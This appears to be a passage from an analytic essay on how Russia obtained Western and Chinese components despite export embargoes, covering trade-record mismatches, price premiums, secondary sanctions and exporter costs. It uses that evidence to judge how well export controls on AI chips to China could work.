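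- For static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, China replaced almost all the lost supply and accounted for 95% of reported exports to Russia in 2025.
- For parts of radar, display and transmission equipment, China's share doubled to 81%, but only because other suppliers left. The value of its own sales fell by more than half.
- For processors and controllers, Hong Kong took over, probably by passing on Western chips. Its monthly sales of Tier 1 chips barely matched what Dutch suppliers alone had sold before.

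Good customs records end in 2023. Public trade data can't separate Chinese-made goods from Western ones that pass through China (KSE Institute, 2026), so evidence on later years comes mostly from captured weapons. Of nearly 2,800 foreign parts that Ukraine had catalogued by early 2024, 72% came from the United States and 4% from China (Re: Russia, 2024). In December 2025, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said that about 70% of the parts in Russian drones and missiles were Chinese (Литвин, 2025, *РФ збирає БПЛА і ракети переважно з китайських деталей*). These figures suggest a shift toward Chinese parts, but they probably don't measure the same things, and a factory may have bought a chip years before Ukrainians found it.

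Russia also tried to use its own chips. Missile makers switched to Russian chips in 2025, found them inadequate and went back to American ones in 2026, according to h.ua's *Росія повернулася до американських мікрочипів у виробництві ракет* (2026), which summarizes Ukrainian reports. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *GRU involvement in importing dual-use goods* describes an industry that imports even basic components because domestic ones don't meet military standards.

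Russia's missile production grew despite the embargo. *Re: Russia* reports about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and 115 at the end of 2023, and h.ua puts Russia's capacity in October 2026 at more than 200. Russia might have built more without the embargo, but it got enough chips to quadruple its output.

### How trade records reveal evasion

Goods bound from Europe for Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan often cross Russia, and all three countries belong to a customs union with it. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, looked for goods that left Europe for these countries and never arrived. They compared two records of the same trade:

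share that arrives = imports the destination reports ÷ exports the origin reports

The ratio of reported imports to reported exports is normally close to 1. For one category of vehicle parts sent to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, it was between 0.89 and 1.10 from 2017 to 2021, then fell to 0.30 in 2022. About two-thirds of the parts had apparently disappeared on the way, most likely in Russia. Across all products, more than $2 billion in goods went missing each year. For Taiwanese server shipments, the importing country instead reports more than the exporting one.

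These routes took two to four months to set up. But the extra trade through the three countries, including the goods that vanished, came to less than a tenth of the direct European sales Russia lost. The share was higher for some products. For portable computers, extra exports to the three countries exceeded the whole loss in direct sales to Russia.

Mismatches between import and export records can also mislead, because import values include freight and insurance while export values don't, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. A gap isn't evidence of who received the missing goods. Product categories are broad, so a suspicious shipment may contain nothing illegal. If Kazakh shops used to buy European goods from Russian distributors and now order them directly, European exports to Kazakhstan will rise without any evasion.

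Missing data cause larger errors. Russia stopped publishing detailed figures in 2022, and its suppliers have reason to hide what they sell. The United Arab Emirates reports no product-level trade, although the KSE Institute earlier traced about 5% of Russia's 2023 priority imports to the country. Risinger and colleagues suspect that China and Hong Kong report too little. Hong Kong also imports so many Western chips for its normal business that the ones it passes on to Russia don't stand out.

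### What Russia pays

Buyers who have to go through intermediaries usually pay more, so some researchers and officials treat a higher price as a sign that an embargo is working. The KSE Institute defines the premium as:

premium = price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay − 1

A premium of 300% means four times the normal price. Korhonen and Simola's *From sanctions to price surges* (2025), a study for the Bank of Finland, instead measured how much prices had risen since 2021. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) and Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* report the study's main figures.

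| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Korhonen and Simola | Chinese prices for controlled goods, 2021 to 2024 | up 87% for Russia, 9% for other countries |
| Korhonen and Simola | Prices of controlled goods from 14 countries, 2021 to 2024 | up 75% |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Priority goods, before and after February 2022 | up 122% |
| Chupilkin and colleagues, *Decision to leave* | Western brands compared with neutral brands | up about 25% more |
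| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia and China's other customers pay China, 2025 | premium of about 300% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia and the rest of the world pay all suppliers | premium below 50% for most of the war |

All the studies find higher prices, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the method. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same products. If Russian buyers now get their high-quality parts from China instead of Germany, the average price of Chinese exports to Russia rises even if no single part costs more. The overall premium seems to have declined recently, and Risinger and Hilgenstock have not yet explained why.

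Higher prices can raise the value of trade even as its volume falls. According to Ukrinform, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the volume fell by 13%, which implies that the average price roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.0).

A price premium matters little if the part is a small share of the final cost. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains 200 imported chips at $50 each. If the price of the chips quadruples, the missile costs only 3% more, an increase that a government at war will pay.

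### Pressure on banks and traders

Secondary sanctions punish companies in third countries for dealing with sanctioned companies. In December 2023, President Biden authorized them against foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. A bank that loses access to the dollar system may have to close, so most banks would rather drop a Russian customer.

India seems to have responded to the American threat. Its exports to Russia of Tier 3.A goods, which include simple electronic components and navigation equipment, were at most about $10 million a month in 2023 and reached $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association that July, and by September the exports had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the threat, though India and Russia were also trying to balance their trade.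 Malaysia's exports of bearings, optics and similar goods fell from $20 million in August 2024 to under $1 million in most months of 2025.

Sanctions pressure had less effect on China. Its share of the trade stayed high, and Chinese sellers did not sharply raise their premium after the December 2023 order, as they probably would have if they had suddenly seen much more risk. Some routes have also recovered. bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* cites a 2025 increase in shipments of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia.

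Banks can block evasion without any threat, because they have to check their customers. In *Lost in transit*, Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting of products that traders usually buy with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller. The European Union's February 2023 ban on the transit of military-use goods through Russia also helped. Losses of those goods then fell relative to other goods, though they didn't stop. In *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, Funke and Wende (2025) reach a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of trade, in which targeted secondary sanctions do impede Russia's imports of critical technology.

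### From missile chips to AI chips

AI chips differ from the chips in a missile in ways that mostly make a large-scale embargo easier to enforce.

| | Chips for missiles | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one | often a few dollars to a few hundred | about $30,000 for an H200 |
| Number needed | tens of thousands a month | 10 to 18 to hold one copy of Kimi K3; millions for a national service |
| Makers | many, selling through distributors worldwide | very few, with Nvidia far ahead |
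| Support after the sale | none; the chip works once | power, cooling, repairs and software for years |
| Visibility | a parcel is enough | a few servers are easy to hide, a huge data center is not |
| Renting | impossible | possible from almost anywhere |

In the example above, 200 missiles a month need 40,000 chips worth $2 million. That is a tenth of what Russia spent on Dutch Tier 1 chips in an ordinary month of 2021, so an embargo could stop nine-tenths of that trade and still leave enough chips for every missile. At the prices Chinese sellers were asking in October 2026, the same $2 million buys two H200 servers, which can run one copy of Kimi K3. Solving a hundred million hard problems a day would take almost 11 million H100-class chips, which would cost about $330 billion at $30,000 each. That is 30 times the $11 billion of suspicious server trade that Nanos and colleagues found in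 2026.

Price premiums also matter more for AI. If chips make up 60% of a data center's cost and their price triples, the center costs 2.2 times as much, and the same budget buys less than half the computing power. Almost any government could still afford a few servers, however.

Owners of smuggled AI chips also have to keep them running without Nvidia's help, which is much easier with two servers than with thousands. Two servers would draw about as much power as a small office building. Running 11 million chips would take around 15 gigawatts, which exceeds the output of a dozen large power stations.

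Russia's main alternative supplier is China, the world's largest manufacturer, but China has no comparable supplier of AI chips.

China has two advantages over Russia. Russia fires its chips in missiles and has to keep evading the embargo to replace them, whereas AI chips last for years. And while a missile has to carry its own chips, a company in Beijing can use chips that stay abroad, and this use doesn't appear in customs records.

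Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. If controls stopped only 27 to 50% of them, in line with the Russian results, 1 to 1.5 million would still arrive, enough to expand China's AI services considerably. So controls aimed at a whole economy have to work much better than the embargo on Russia did, which is possible because so few companies make AI chips. But even controls that stopped 99.9% would let through 2,000 chips, enough to run 125 copies of Kimi K3 on a few demanding jobs, such as searching for software flaws.

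### What controls cost the exporters

An embargo also costs the companies that can no longer sell. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined how American suppliers fared when the US government put their Chinese customers on its export control lists. The main stock-market sample covers 156 suppliers from 2010 to 2022. Their shares fell 2.5% more than general market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million each and about $130 billion in total.

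Revenue, profits and employment also fell. The suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries over the next three years. They also stopped selling to Chinese customers who weren't on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods. The controls therefore reduced trade that the law still allowed, which added to the suppliers' losses.

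The targeted Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States sold more. CEPA's *US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis* presents this as a sign that the controls are backfiring, and cites another study in which controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology companies to produce more high-quality innovations. On this view, controls reduce their own effectiveness because American companies lose the revenue that pays for their next products, while their Chinese competitors gain customers.

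The second half of that argument is well supported, for example by Huawei's growing chip business. The evidence for the first half is weaker. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant cut in the suppliers' capital spending. The fall in share prices measures the losses investors expected, and the sample ends in 2022, before the AI boom. Nvidia has since lost most of its Chinese data-center business and still struggles to make enough chips for its other customers.

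The embargo on Russia was cheap compared with controls on China. Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the coalition's priority goods even before the war. *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre 2026) found that French exporters as a whole lost little, though a few companies lost a lot. China is a far larger customer, so controls on it give many more companies a reason to lobby against them. Washington can more easily resist that pressure while Nvidia can sell nearly all its chips elsewhere. If demand outside China weakened, each barred sale would cost Nvidia more, and the company would have a stronger case for loosening the rules.
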